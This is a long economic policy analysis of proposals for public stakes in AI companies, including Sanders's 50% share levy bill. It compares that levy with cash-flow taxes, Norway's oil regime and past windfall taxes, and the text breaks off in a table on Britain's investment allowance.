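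Politicians' views on government stakes in AI companies have not split along party lines. Trump, a Republican, has said that he and Sanders, a democratic socialist, "aren't that far apart" on the economics. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, they differ in motive and method, with Trump wanting voluntary deals that make a profit and Sanders a compulsory levy. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payments. The strongest Republican objection came from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who warned that nationalising AI would speed up the merging of corporations and government.

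The companies also support some public share in AI's gains, though not necessarily government stakes. Anthropic has proposed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested investment accounts for everyone and taxes on the relevant companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders the public should have equity in AI companies but that 50% was too much.

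### A levy paid in shares: the Sanders bill

Sanders introduced that 50% levy in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. Sales of an AI model count toward that total if the model took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. A company could not avoid the levy by dividing its sales among subsidiaries, because the bill counts related companies together.

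The threshold has no phase-in, so a company with receipts of exactly $200 million owes nothing, while a company with slightly more owes half its equity. A robotics company approaching the threshold would have a strong reason to delay sales or limit its growth.

The company must pay in newly issued shares, even if its own rules would normally require shareholders' approval. The number it must issue depends on the percentage *s* that the government is to own afterwards:

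> New shares = existing shares × s ÷ (1 − s)

To give the government a 50% stake by issuing new shares, a company must issue as many as it already has. If it has 100 shares, it issues 100 more and the government owns 100 of the 200. A founder with 10 shares still has 10 but now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%.

A purchase also dilutes existing owners, meaning that their percentage falls, but it affects their wealth differently. The table shows the effect on that founder in a company worth $900 billion, assuming that the company's value changes only when money comes in.

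| Event | Total shares | Company's value | Founder's percentage | Founder's shares are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deal | 100 | $900 billion | 10% | $90 billion |
| Government buys 100 new shares for $900 billion | 200 | $1.8 trillion | 5% | $90 billion |
| Government collects 100 new shares as a tax | 200 | $900 billion | 5% | $45 billion |

The founder ends up with 5% of the company in both deals. A purchase leaves the company with $900 billion more in the bank, so the founder loses influence but no money. The levy brings in no money, so the founder loses half the value of the stake as well as half the influence.

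The bill would require the company to issue new shares of every class in proportion. If its founders hold shares with ten votes each, the government would receive the same number of ten-vote shares, giving it half of all the votes. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated from a 60% stake instead of 50%. The bill would also treat many companies that moved abroad as American for tax purposes if their former shareholders still owned more than half of them or their managers mostly stayed in the United States.

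### Splitting AI from other businesses

Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI businesses but no part of the companies' other businesses, so a company such as Alphabet would have to split. The Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, would require each covered company to separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days of the law passing, or of the date the company first meets the definition of a covered company. After that, the AI company could not run, finance or own part of any other kind of business. It also could not share directors or have joint ventures with companies outside AI.

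Ninety days is very little time to divide a company of that size. The company would first have to decide what counts as its AI business, which is as hard as separating AI profits for a tax. That decision could move hundreds of billions of dollars into or out of the levy.

The drafting also causes problems. The bill bars any company engaged in another business from holding an AI company, which, read literally, could stop an insurer from owning shares in one. The tax applies from the completion of the separation or the 90-day deadline, whichever comes first. It is unclear whose shares the Treasury would collect if a company missed the deadline.

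### Who would hold the public's half

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate approval, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own any stake in a covered company, and for five years after leaving they could not work for one.

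The bill does not guarantee that the names on the lists will be bipartisan, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes them that way. Both leaders come from the majority party in their chamber, and one party often controls both chambers. The main protection is that no more than four commissioners can belong to the same party.

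The commission would cast all the votes attached to the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. Those directors could put goals such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of profit. Sanders told reporters that this would let the public stop harmful AI developments.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that one owner would have representatives on the boards of rival companies. American law bars anyone from serving as a director of two competitors, partly to prevent coordination. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The concern seems fair, because even under scrupulous commissioners, directors with the same goals can reach similar decisions without consulting one another.

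The levy needs an act of Congress but not the companies' consent, which a donation would require. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

### Whether the levy is really one-time

Sanders's office and the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* both call the bill's levy a one-time tax. The American Action Forum argues that later share issues would also be taxable, and the bill's text supports this. The bill would tax existing shares once, through an "initial tax" when a company first qualifies, and impose an "additional tax" whenever the company issues more shares, including shares it gives to employees as pay.

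The additional tax works like the initial one. If the company with 200 shares gave 10 new shares to employees, it would have to give 10 more to the government, which would then still own half of the 220 total. Without this rule, the government's stake would fall to 100 of 210 shares, or 47.6%, and a company could keep shrinking that stake by issuing more shares.

The rule becomes expensive when a company raises money. Suppose the $900 billion company has paid the levy and wants to raise $100 billion by selling investors a 10% stake. It must issue 25 shares to the investors and 25 to the government, bringing the total to 250 shares in a company now worth $1 trillion.

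| Owner | Before raising money | After raising money |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 shares, $450 billion | 125 shares, $500 billion |
| Earlier private owners | 100 shares, $450 billion | 100 shares, $400 billion |
| New investors | none | 25 shares, $100 billion |

The new investors get what they paid for, while $50 billion passes from the earlier private owners to the government. In effect, those earlier owners pay a 50% tax on the new money, whether or not the company ever makes a profit. AI developers, which need enormous sums for computing, would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, because the bill does not count loans as equity. Convertible notes would become taxable when their holders exchanged them for shares.

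Paying employees in shares would also cost companies more. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, and if the company had issued new shares for all of it, it would have owed the government an equal number of shares. The tax would apply even to stock options granted before the law passed if employees exercised them after the company became liable.

A narrower rule that exempted shares sold for cash at the market price could protect the value of the government's stake at a lower cost. If the company in the example sold new shares at a fair price without giving the government any, the government's stake would fall from 50% to 45% but still be worth $450 billion. However, the government would no longer hold half of the votes, which Sanders wants as much as the money.

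### Turning shares into cash

Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government's $24 billion stake has not produced any regular income. Shareholders do not necessarily lose when a company keeps its earnings, since the company should become more valuable if it invests them well. But a higher share price does not itself give a government money to spend on schools or payments to residents.

A government can raise money by selling some of its shares. Suppose it owns 10% of a company worth $100 billion and sells 4% of its own shares each year. The first year's sales bring in $400 million. If the company's value grows by 4% a year, the remaining shares will stay worth about $10 billion, so the government can keep raising about $400 million a year. But after ten years it will own only about 6.6% of the company and have proportionally fewer votes.

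A company can also buy back its own shares. If it bought 4% of every shareholder's shares, the government would receive the same $400 million and still own 10%. This works only if the company has cash to spare, which it could also pay out as a dividend.

Very large holdings are harder to sell. Sanders's office estimates that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion, so selling 1% of it would require buyers for $70 billion in shares, almost three times the value of the whole Intel stake. Heavy selling would push down the price of the shares the government kept. If a company were not listed on a stock exchange, the government would have to find private buyers or wait for a listing.

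The bill sets the fund's payments at 5% of the fund's value a year. Sanders has said that the money would come from the companies' dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies are not profitable. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill provides only that payments may not require a sale. It does not forbid the commission to sell voluntarily. If the commission refused to sell and the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have almost nothing to pay out. The commission could use its votes to press for dividends, but that money would come out of what the companies spend on research and computing.

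A government could also borrow against its shares and repay the loan from later sales or dividends, but the shares may fall in value before the loan is due. A $40 billion loan against the Intel stake would have looked cautious in June, when the shares were worth $61 billion, but by November the loan would have exceeded their value by $16 billion.

If shares went directly into people's accounts, as officials have discussed with Trump Accounts, the government would not need to raise cash. Owners could sell their shares once the account's rules allowed it. But people short of money would probably sell first, often to wealthier buyers, and ownership of AI companies could become concentrated again over time.

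## When a tax and a shareholding pay the same

A government can design a tax that brings in the same money as owning part of a company. The tax must apply to cash flow, which is the money a project earns in a year minus everything the company spends on it, including equipment. In a year when spending exceeds income, the government pays the company the shortfall multiplied by the tax rate, instead of making it wait to deduct the loss from a later profit. Economists often call this a Brown tax, after E. Cary Brown, who analysed it in 1948. At a rate of 30%, it gives the government the same money as a partner who owns 30% of the project, pays 30% of the costs and has no vote.

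### The proof

Call the project's cash flow in any year F. It is negative while the company is building and positive once the project earns more than it costs. If the tax rate is t, then:

> Government's receipts from the tax = t × F
>
> Partner's receipts from owning a fraction t = t × F

When F is negative, the government pays a refund and the partner pays a share of the bills, and the two sums are again the same. Because the amounts match every year and in every outcome, they are worth the same at any interest rate and to anyone, however cautious. The investors keep the rest:

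> Investors' receipts = (1 − t) × F

Brown's tax reduces a project's costs and earnings by the same proportion, so a project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing after it. Economists call such a tax neutral. *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum* (Lund, 2014) treats Brown's tax and state participation as two ways to implement the same neutral tax. *The Right Tax at the Right Time* (Kleinbard, 2016) describes the government as a co-investor when it lets investors deduct their costs immediately, and adds that a progressive rate destroys this partnership because the government then takes a larger share of gains than of losses.

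The partner in the proof joins at the start and pays a share of the project's costs. Kleinbard notes that a company's rents look like normal returns to an investor who arrives later and pays the market price. Buying 5% of Anthropic on the stock exchange is therefore a poor substitute for a 5% cash-flow tax in place since the company was founded.

The rate also has to stay the same. Suppose a company deducts $100 of spending when the rate is 30%, and the rate has risen to 50% by the time the project returns $110. The investors put in $70 and get back $55. Sinn (1989) describes Brown's tax as neutral at a constant rate, and asks how neutral it remains when companies expect the rate to change.

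Refunds can encourage risky investment. Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, studied an income tax with and without full loss offset, and distinguished investors' own risk from the total risk they share with the government. An investor who wants $100 at stake can spend $143 under a 30% Brown tax, because the government covers $43. If the larger project earns the same rate of return as the smaller one would have, the investor gains or loses the same amount as without the tax, but total risk is 43% higher.

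Kaplow's *Taxation and Risk Taking* (1994) extends the idea to a wide range of taxes. Each is equivalent to some mix of a wage tax, a tax on existing wealth and a change in the government's own investments. A government that taxes risky returns therefore already has something like a portfolio of risky assets.

### One investment, three outcomes

Suppose investors put $100 into a project that is equally likely to return $300, $100 or $20. The table shows what the government gains or loses under four arrangements, each at 30%. The windfall tax applies to any profit above zero.

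| Arrangement | Project returns $300 | Project returns $100 | Project returns $20 | Government's average | Investors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax with refunds | +$60 | $0 | −$24 | +$12 | +$28 |
| Stake, paid for at cost | +$60 | $0 | −$24 | +$12 | +$28 |
| Stake, taken without payment | +$90 | +$30 | +$6 | +$42 | −$2 |
| Windfall tax, no refunds | +$60 | $0 | $0 | +$20 | +$20 |

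Without government involvement, the investors would gain $40 on average, a return of 40%. Under the cash-flow tax they gain $28, but they have put in only $70, so the return is still 40%. The windfall tax cuts it to 20%, because they bear all of any loss. Investors who needed a 25% return would accept the project under the cash-flow tax and refuse it under the windfall tax, even though both taxes have the same rate and collect the same $60 if the project succeeds.

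The stake taken without payment is by far the harshest arrangement. The government collects $42 on average from a project that creates only $40, so investors would lose money and would not start it. In this example the stake amounts to a 30% tax on revenue, since the government takes a share of revenue and pays none of the costs. The project would have to return more than $143 on average for investors to gain anything.

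### Losses, timing and coverage

The cash-flow tax raises less than the windfall tax in this example because the government loses $24 when the project fails. Such payments would be hard to defend. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. If its cash flow was about the same, a 30% Brown tax would have required the Treasury to pay the company about $3.3 billion for that quarter. Buying a stake at cost would require the same spending, but voters might accept it more easily because the government would own shares.

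Under both arrangements, the government also pays first and collects later. With a windfall tax or a free stake, it pays nothing but still has to wait for cash.

A sudden fall in value affects the instruments differently. If the project looks worth $300 after a year but drops to $20 before paying anything out, the government's 30% stake falls from $90 to $6. A tax on profits collects nothing, because the project never made a profit. A one-off cash charge on the paper gain, collected at the peak, would have raised $60 but left the investors with a much larger loss. If a company earns profits before it collapses, the government keeps the tax it collected on them, but as a shareholder it can lose its share of any profits left in the company.

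The comparison so far assumes that the government has the same share of every project. A tax normally reaches every company that meets its definition, while a negotiated stake covers only those that agree. Suppose two developers compete, and the winner will be worth $1 trillion and the loser nothing. A 5% stake in one of them will be worth either $50 billion or nothing, but 2.5% of both will be worth $25 billion whoever wins. OpenAI's offer of 5% would make the public's return depend on OpenAI alone unless its rivals made similar offers.

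Opponents of the Sanders bill have also used this equivalence. *Tech companies feel the Bern*, from the advocacy group the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, argues that federal and state corporate taxes, at 21% and 5%, already make the government about a 25% shareholder. That is partly right for profitable companies, since the Treasury in effect pays part of the cost of their equipment by letting them deduct much of it at once. But American law does not normally refund losses, so a developer without profits has to carry them forward. The government then shares in any later profits without having shared the costs when they were incurred. The 25% figure therefore overstates how much of a partner the government is to a new company.

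### Investors who expect another levy

A government can avoid discouraging a particular project by waiting until it has succeeded to claim a share of the gains. If it takes 30% of the $300 without warning, the investors cannot go back and spend less. Sanders's levy on the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic have already issued would work in much the same way, since the companies' past models exist whatever Congress does. Economists generally regard a tax on past gains as one of the least harmful ways to raise money, provided that nobody expected it or expects another.

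After one windfall tax, investors have good reason to expect another. A government has an incentive to promise low taxes before a company invests and to break that promise afterwards, which economists call time inconsistency. The reasons for the first tax, such as large private gains and a shortage of public money, will often still apply when the next company succeeds.

Even a small chance of repetition can deter investment. The $100 million AI model in the earlier example had a one-in-five chance of returning $550 million, just enough to give investors an expected return of 10%. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the government would take half of the payoff from a success, the expected payoff would fall from $110 million to $104.5 million and the expected return to 4.5%. At a one-in-four chance, the expected payoff would be about $96 million, less than they invested. This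 project would not go ahead, though one with a lot of rent still could.

Anyone who has bought AI shares since June 2026 could have known about the Sanders levy. An investor who gave it a one-in-ten chance of becoming law would pay about 5% less for a share in a covered company.

One advantage of taking shares instead of cash is that the government gains from a company's later growth without another levy, so it has less reason to impose one. Investors would still have to believe that a government willing to take 50% of a company would not take more.

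### What new companies would face

The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that new companies would become subject to the Sanders levy when they reached the $200 million threshold. Each company would face the initial levy only once, but it would apply to the industry permanently, so it would not surprise anyone founding an AI company.

Suppose the investors in the one-in-five model expect any success to pass the threshold. The levy would leave them with half of the $550 million, or $275 million, so their expected payoff on a $100 million investment would be $55 million. To earn 10%, they would need a success worth $1.1 billion, twice as much as before. The four in five companies that fail would probably never reach $200 million in sales, so the government would take nothing from them, but it would not share their costs either. The threshold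 exempts companies while they are small, but it also means that the levy falls almost entirely on those that succeed.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed the one-time equity tax on generative AI firms that Sanders adapted. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that shareholders would bear most of the cost, because the tax dilutes their holdings. That is convincing for people who own shares when the tax arrives. But later investors would expect the tax and pay less for their shares, so a start-up would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. Founders and early employees would bear much of that cost, and if the tax kept a company from starting, its would-be customers would lose too.

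Founders also bear a cost that no tax authority can refund, because it appears in no accounts. An engineer who works for three years at half the usual salary in return for shares has invested the missing pay, and a levy on the shares takes half of the reward for that work. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the related point that Norway's public wealth came from oil, whereas AI's value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. This difference matters less for companies that have already made their main breakthroughs, but nobody knows which companies those are.

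### Raising money after a 50% levy

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer that had already paid the levy would face a new cost each time it sold shares, because it would have to give the government an equal number. The earlier example of a $900 billion company that raised $100 billion assumed that the new money added exactly $100 billion to the company's value. The more important question is how much value the money would have to add for the private owners to want to raise it.

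The new investors must receive shares worth the $100 billion they pay. The government receives the same number of shares for nothing, also worth $100 billion. The existing owners keep what is left, half of it private. If V is the value that the new spending adds, in billions of dollars:

> Private owners' holding afterwards = (900 + V − 200) ÷ 2
>
> Private owners' gain = V ÷ 2 − 100

The existing private owners had $450 billion before, so they gain only if V is more than $200 billion. A data centre that cost $100 billion and was worth $150 billion would be a good investment for the country, but the private owners would lose $25 billion while the government gained $75 billion. The government, with half the votes, would therefore have reason to press for the share sale, and the other owners would try to stop it.

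The matching rule has a much larger effect than the size of the stake. If the government owned half but received no free shares when the company sold new ones at a fair price, the private owners would gain (V − 100) ÷ 2, and the data centre would make them $25 billion. They would gain the same amount if the company paid for the data centre from its own earnings or with a loan, since it would sell no new shares. A matching rule would therefore be a minor problem for a profitable chip maker and a serious one for a developer that depends on outside money. The developer could borrow instead, but fixed interest payments are dangerous for a company without steady profits, and in a bankruptcy the public's shares could become worthless.

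A smaller matched stake discourages fundraising less. At 5%, a $100 billion investment would have to be worth more than $105.3 billion for private owners to gain. OpenAI could instead offer a gift of 5% of its shares with no right to further ones, which would not discourage fundraising.

The government could also pay for its matching shares, as the partner in the proof would. Private investors and the Treasury would then each provide $50 billion, and private owners would gain from any investment worth more than it cost. But if Anthropic sold shares to pay for all of its $895.4 billion in commitments, the government would have to provide about $448 billion.

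### Norway's tax and its direct share

Norway uses both a tax close to Brown's and a state share in oil and gas projects. Oil companies pay ordinary company tax at 22% and a special petroleum tax at 71.8%, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. They subtract the ordinary tax before calculating the special one, so the combined rate is 78%. Since 2022 companies have deducted investments in full from the income subject to the special tax in the year they make them, and the state refunds the special-tax value of a loss the following year. Companies still deduct investments over six years under the ordinary tax, so the system as a whole is only approximately neutral.

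The state has also owned part of many fields, pipelines and onshore plants directly since 1985, through the State's Direct Financial Interest. It pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the revenue. Lund reports that the share varies between production licences from zero to 58%, which brings the state's total take to between 78% and 91%.

Suppose companies drill a well for 100 million kroner in a licence where the state owns 58%. The state pays 58 million as an owner. The companies pay 42 million, and if the tax refunds 78% of that, they bear only about 9 million. If the well finds oil worth 300 million, the companies keep about 28 million after tax. That is three times their cost after the refund, the same multiple they would have earned without the state. If the well is dry, the public loses about 91 million.

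The sums are large and vary widely from year to year. Statistics Norway's *Soaring revenues caused by high gas prices* estimates that in 2022, when gas prices were exceptionally high, the state collected 884 billion kroner in oil company taxes and made an operating surplus of about 530 billion from its direct share. It also records negative taxes for 2020. Petoro, the state company that manages the direct share, reports that its net cash flow was 186 billion kroner in 2021 and 528 billion in 2022. Norwegian Petroleum puts tax payments for 2025 at about 374 billion.

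Lund gives several possible reasons for Norway to use both instruments, even if they bring in the same kind of money. As a partner in a licence, the state has a say in decisions, although voting rules prevent Petoro from deciding alone even where the state owns a majority. The state can also take a larger share of promising fields without writing a different tax law for each. The tax suits American oil companies because the United States recognises it as a tax and does not tax the same income again. A direct share alone would not have that effect. Partners in a licence can also watch one another's spending, which is useful when a 78% tax gives each company a reason to move costs into Norway.

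Norway's early terms were much less neutral. The state founded the oil company Statoil in 1972, and until 1992 the other companies in a licence paid Statoil's share of exploration. During exploration, this arrangement resembled the stake taken without payment in the table, because the state had a claim on discoveries but paid nothing for dry wells. The special tax rate also followed the oil price, rising from 25% in 1975 to 35% in 1980 and falling to 30% in 1986. Companies therefore had reason to expect that success would bring higher taxes.

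From 1986 the state gradually removed these features. In 2005 it began refunding the tax value of exploration losses, partly because established companies could deduct exploration from existing income while newcomers had nothing to deduct it from. American AI companies face a similar difference today, since Microsoft can use its deductions at once while a loss-making developer has to wait. The number of companies in Norway rose from 30 in 2000–2002 to more than 50 in 2007–2011, and Lund notes that the rise began while the oil price was still low. The timing fits the reforms, but we can't separate their effect from that of other changes on this evidence.

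Lund does not recommend that other countries simply copy the system, because the state must be rich enough to carry the costs and risks. A poorer country could start with a lower rate and later take larger shares in new licences only. Because the terms of existing projects would stay the same, companies would have less reason to fear unexpected changes.

Oil is also easier to tax than AI because an oil field cannot move. A neutral tax does not change whether a project is worth doing, but it can change where a company does it. In the $100 example, the investors gain $28 on average under Norway-style terms at 30%, compared with $40 in a country without the tax. If they can build only one such project, they will prefer the country without the tax, even though their percentage return is the same in both.

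Norway can also control its costs by deciding how many licences to award each year. AI developers decide for themselves how fast to spend, and Anthropic alone has $70 billion in commitments due within twelve months. A government that promised to refund 30% of such spending could limit its bill only by capping the refunds, but then some losses would go unrefunded and the tax would again discourage investment.

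## What energy and utility levies raised and what they did to investment

Norway adjusted its petroleum taxes over several decades, but most governments that tax a windfall act soon after a price jumps and have to guess how much the tax will raise. Anyone can compare the guess with actual revenue a few years later. The effect on investment is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent without the tax, and the war or oil shock that prompts the tax also changes their plans. Most of the evidence here comes from four levies: an American tax on crude oil in the 1980s, a British charge on privatised utilities in 1997, the EU's levy for 2022 and 2023, and the levy on North Sea producers that Britain introduced in 2022.

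### The American oil tax of 1980

From 1971 the American government held down the price of domestic oil. When President Jimmy Carter decided in 1979 to phase out the controls, oil from old wells was selling for about $6 a barrel and the market price was about $24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Companies had drilled those wells expecting the controlled price, so the increase was close to a pure windfall. Many people doubted that Congress would accept the end of price controls without a tax on the gains, and Carter signed one into law in April 1980. Although Congress called it a windfall profit tax, it was an excise on the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price, and the producer's costs hardly affected the amount owed.

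Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the tax to raise $393 billion by 1990. It raised $80 billion.

| Fiscal year | Forecast made in 1980 | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $21.0 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 1982 | $32.3 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 1983 | $35.1 billion | $15.7 billion |
| 1984 | $37.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 1985 | $39.5 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 1986 | $40.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
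| 1987 | $52.5 billion | $15 million |
| Total, 1980–90 | $392.9 billion | $80.1 billion |

Revenue fell short mainly because the oil price forecasts were too high. In 1979 some analysts expected $50 to $60 a barrel by 1985. The price instead declined gradually from 1982, then collapsed from about $30 in the autumn of 1985 to just over $10 the next summer. Meanwhile the law raised the base price with inflation, from an average of $12.81 in 1980 to $19.54 in 1988 for oil from older reservoirs. The tax applied to the gap between the two prices, which shrank until there was nothing left to tax. The IRS, the federal tax agency, acknowledged while the tax was still in force that its revenue target assumed prices well above the actual ones. Falling American output also reduced receipts, as did a 1981 law that cut the rate on newly discovered oil and exempted many small wells.

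Of the $80 billion collected, the government's net gain was about $38 billion, or 47 cents of each dollar, compared with a 1980 forecast of $223 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from the profits on which they paid income tax, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion. Another $5.5 billion fell on oil that the government itself owned, and buyers paid that much less for it.

American producers could not pass the tax on to refiners, who could buy untaxed imported oil at the world price. The tax therefore came entirely out of what producers earned on each barrel, and some of them pumped less. How much less depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output changes when the price changes by 1%. The Congressional Research Service found no reliable value in the research it surveyed, so it tried three. With elasticities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it estimated that the tax reduced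 American output between 1980 and 1986 by 1.2%, 3% and 4.8%.

In *Taxes and US Oil Production*, Rao (2018) measured how oil producers respond to price rather than assuming a response. This is usually hard because wells producing the same kind of oil all face the same price. When price and output fall together, a researcher can't tell whether producers are reacting to today's price or to something else that changed at the same time, such as their expectations about next year's price.

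The windfall profit tax removed that obstacle by taxing similar wells very differently. At a selling price of $32.37, the world average in 1980, a large company with an old well owed 70% of the difference between that price and a base price of about $12.81. The tax came to $13.69, which left the company $18.68. A company selling the same grade of oil from a newly drilled well owed 30% of the difference above a base of about $16.55, or $4.75, which left it $27.62. Rao assembled monthly records of about 140,000 onshore wells in California over 31 years from 1977 and calculated each well's after-tax price. The study then measured how a well's output changed with its after-tax price, after allowing for whatever affected all the wells in a given month.

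A 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced output by roughly 3% to 3.7%. Nearly all of the reduction came from wells that kept pumping, but more slowly. Operators shut down few wells because of the tax, and there was no sign that companies moved production from heavily to lightly taxed wells. Earlier studies of national totals had mostly found much weaker responses, with elasticities below 0.1. If California's wells were typical, putting Rao's range into the Congressional Research Service's calculation gives a national loss of about 2% of output, or around 500 million barrels over seven years.

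The 2% estimate covers only existing wells, so it leaves out any that companies decided not to drill. The tax was also temporary, so an operator who expected it to end could leave oil in the ground and sell it later. A permanent tax gives much less reason to wait, so Rao treats the estimate as an upper limit on how existing wells would respond to one.

Producers pumped less oil under the tax than they would have at an untaxed market price, but that was probably not an option in 1980. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the United States depended less on imported oil with the tax and uncontrolled prices than it would have with price controls and no tax.

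### Britain's one-off charge of 1997

The 1997 tax on privatised utilities had almost none of these problems. It raised about £5 billion in two instalments, and the new Labour government spent most of the money on helping unemployed people into work. The Treasury could forecast the yield with confidence because the formula used only sale prices and profits already on record, so later changes in electricity or water prices could not affect what a company owed.

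Companies could not reduce their bills by investing less, so the charge could have affected investment only indirectly, by taking cash from companies that found it hard to borrow or by making investors expect another charge. The first effect is unlikely to have mattered much, since utilities with a steady regulated income can usually borrow cheaply. The second is difficult to test. Regulators reviewed the utilities' prices and spending plans every few years, and investment after 1997 depended heavily on their decisions. Nearly all the privatised utilities also paid at the same time, so there is no good comparison group. The case that the tax did little harm therefore rests mostly on its design.

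### The EU levy of 2022 and 2023

The EU levy, which taxed fossil fuel companies on profits well above their 2018–21 average, raised slightly more than the €25 billion the European Commission had estimated. By 30 June 2024 governments had collected €26.15 billion, including €16.5 billion on 2022 profits, and expected a final total of €28.66 billion.

Only about €15.7 billion of that total came from the 16 countries that used the EU's formula. The other €10.4 billion came from eight countries that used their own national measures, including €6.3 billion from Italy. EU law required these measures to have similar aims, follow similar rules and raise at least a comparable amount, but they did not have to use the same threshold or definition of profit.

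The money was also very unevenly spread. The amounts per resident below use rough population figures.

| Country | Profits taxed | Collected by June 2024 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2022 and 2023 | €6,927 million | about €190 |
| Italy | 2022 and 2023 | €6,310 million | about €105 |
| Netherlands | 2022 | €5,629 million | about €315 |
| Czechia | 2023 | €1,564 million | about €145 |
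| Spain | 2022 and 2023 | €1,479 million | about €30 |
| Ireland | 2022 and 2023 | €267 million | about €50 |
| Germany | 2022 and 2023 | €113 million | about €1 |
| France | 2022 | €67 million | about €1 |

Poland, Italy and the Netherlands collected 72% of the total. In June 2024 Germany still expected €1 billion from 2023 profits, but even with that it would have collected less than a sixth of Poland's total, with more than twice Poland's population. Croatia, Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Sweden had rules in place but collected nothing. Part of the variation reflects the years and rates each country chose. Ireland, which charged 75% instead of the minimum 33%, collected more than twice as much as Germany had. But the biggest factor is probably where the companies were. Lithuanian and Dutch households both paid more for gas in 2022, but the levy gave the Lithuanian government no money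 to help, because it could tax only companies with excess profits in Lithuania.

The levy was meant to fund help for households, and eleven governments spent all of their proceeds this way. Energy support cost EU countries about €190 billion in 2022 and €150 billion in 2023, so the €28.66 billion the levy was expected to raise would cover only about 8% of that. The money also came late. When the Commission first reported, at the end of 2023, governments had collected €6.85 billion of the €17.6 billion they expected from 2022 profits, and the wholesale price of gas had already fallen by about two-thirds from its 2022 average.

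The Commission's reports cover revenue, prices and spending, but do not estimate the effect on investment. The effect in 2022 was probably small, because the levy came so late in the year. Only some governments taxed 2023 profits, so a test like Rao's could in principle compare Polish companies with Dutch ones, which owed nothing on that year's profits. But the result would be hard to trust. Rao had data on 140,000 wells, whereas most EU countries have only a few large oil and gas companies, some of which operate in several countries and can move spending between them. Governments also chose which years to tax, and at what rates, knowing roughly what their companies had earned.

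### Britain's levy on North Sea profits

Britain's Energy Profits Levy is a surcharge on all oil and gas production profits, on top of permanent taxes of 40%. It raised £2.6 billion in its first financial year, according to *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024) from HMRC, the tax authority. Receipts rose in the second year and have fallen since, although the rate went up again in November 2024. HMRC's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025) gives the figures for the second and third years, and *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026), from the accountancy firm RSM UK, reports the latest year from HMRC's monthly data.

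| Financial year | Levy rate | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 25%, then 35% from January 2023 | £2.6 billion |
| 2023–24 | 35% | £3.6 billion |
| 2024–25 | 35%, then 38% from November 2024 | £2.9 billion |
| 2025–26 | 38% | £2.5 billion |

The energy profits levy raised about £11.5 billion in total over four years. A separate official series in the Scottish Government's *Government expenditure & revenue Scotland 2025-26* (2026) gives lower figures of £3.2 billion in 2023–24 and £2.5 billion in each of the next two years. HMRC attributes the fall in revenue in 2024–25 mainly to lower energy prices and production. In the Grantham Research Institute's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of energy profits levy*, Bob Ward of the London School of Economics says the British government spent £44 billion on protecting consumers from high energy prices in 2022 and 2023. All its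 oil and gas taxes together raised £19.6 billion in the three years from 2022–23. The levy raised about £9 billion of that, or a fifth of what the government spent.

The levy's future revenue is as uncertain as the American tax's was. In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, expected the levy to raise £2.5 billion over the five years to 2030–31. In October it expected £9 billion, according to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The rate had not changed, but conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. In the near term, markets expected oil to cost 30% more and gas 80% more than in the March forecast. Higher prices increase profits and also keep the levy in force for longer. The levy ends early if oil and gas prices both stay below set levels for six months, and the OBR now expects that to happen two years later than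 it did in March.

The OBR (2025) found that its oil and gas forecasts were repeatedly too high between 2010 and 2016 but mostly too low for 2022–23 and 2023–24. Despite the recent rise in oil prices, levy receipts fell to £762 million in July 2026 from £928 million a year earlier, according to RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026).

### Paying companies to invest

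The British government worried from the start that the levy would reduce investment, so it offered companies an unusually large deduction. At first a company could subtract £180 from its taxable profit for every £100 it invested in oil and gas production. In January 2023 the government cut this to £129, and in November 2024 to the ordinary £100. The table shows the combined effect of these changes, the levy's rate and the 40% permanent taxes. It assumes the company had enough profit to use its deductions and ignores a smaller allowance within the permanent taxes.

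| Period | Tax on £100 of profit | Tax saved by investing £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | £40 | £40 |
| May to December 2022 | £65 | £85 |
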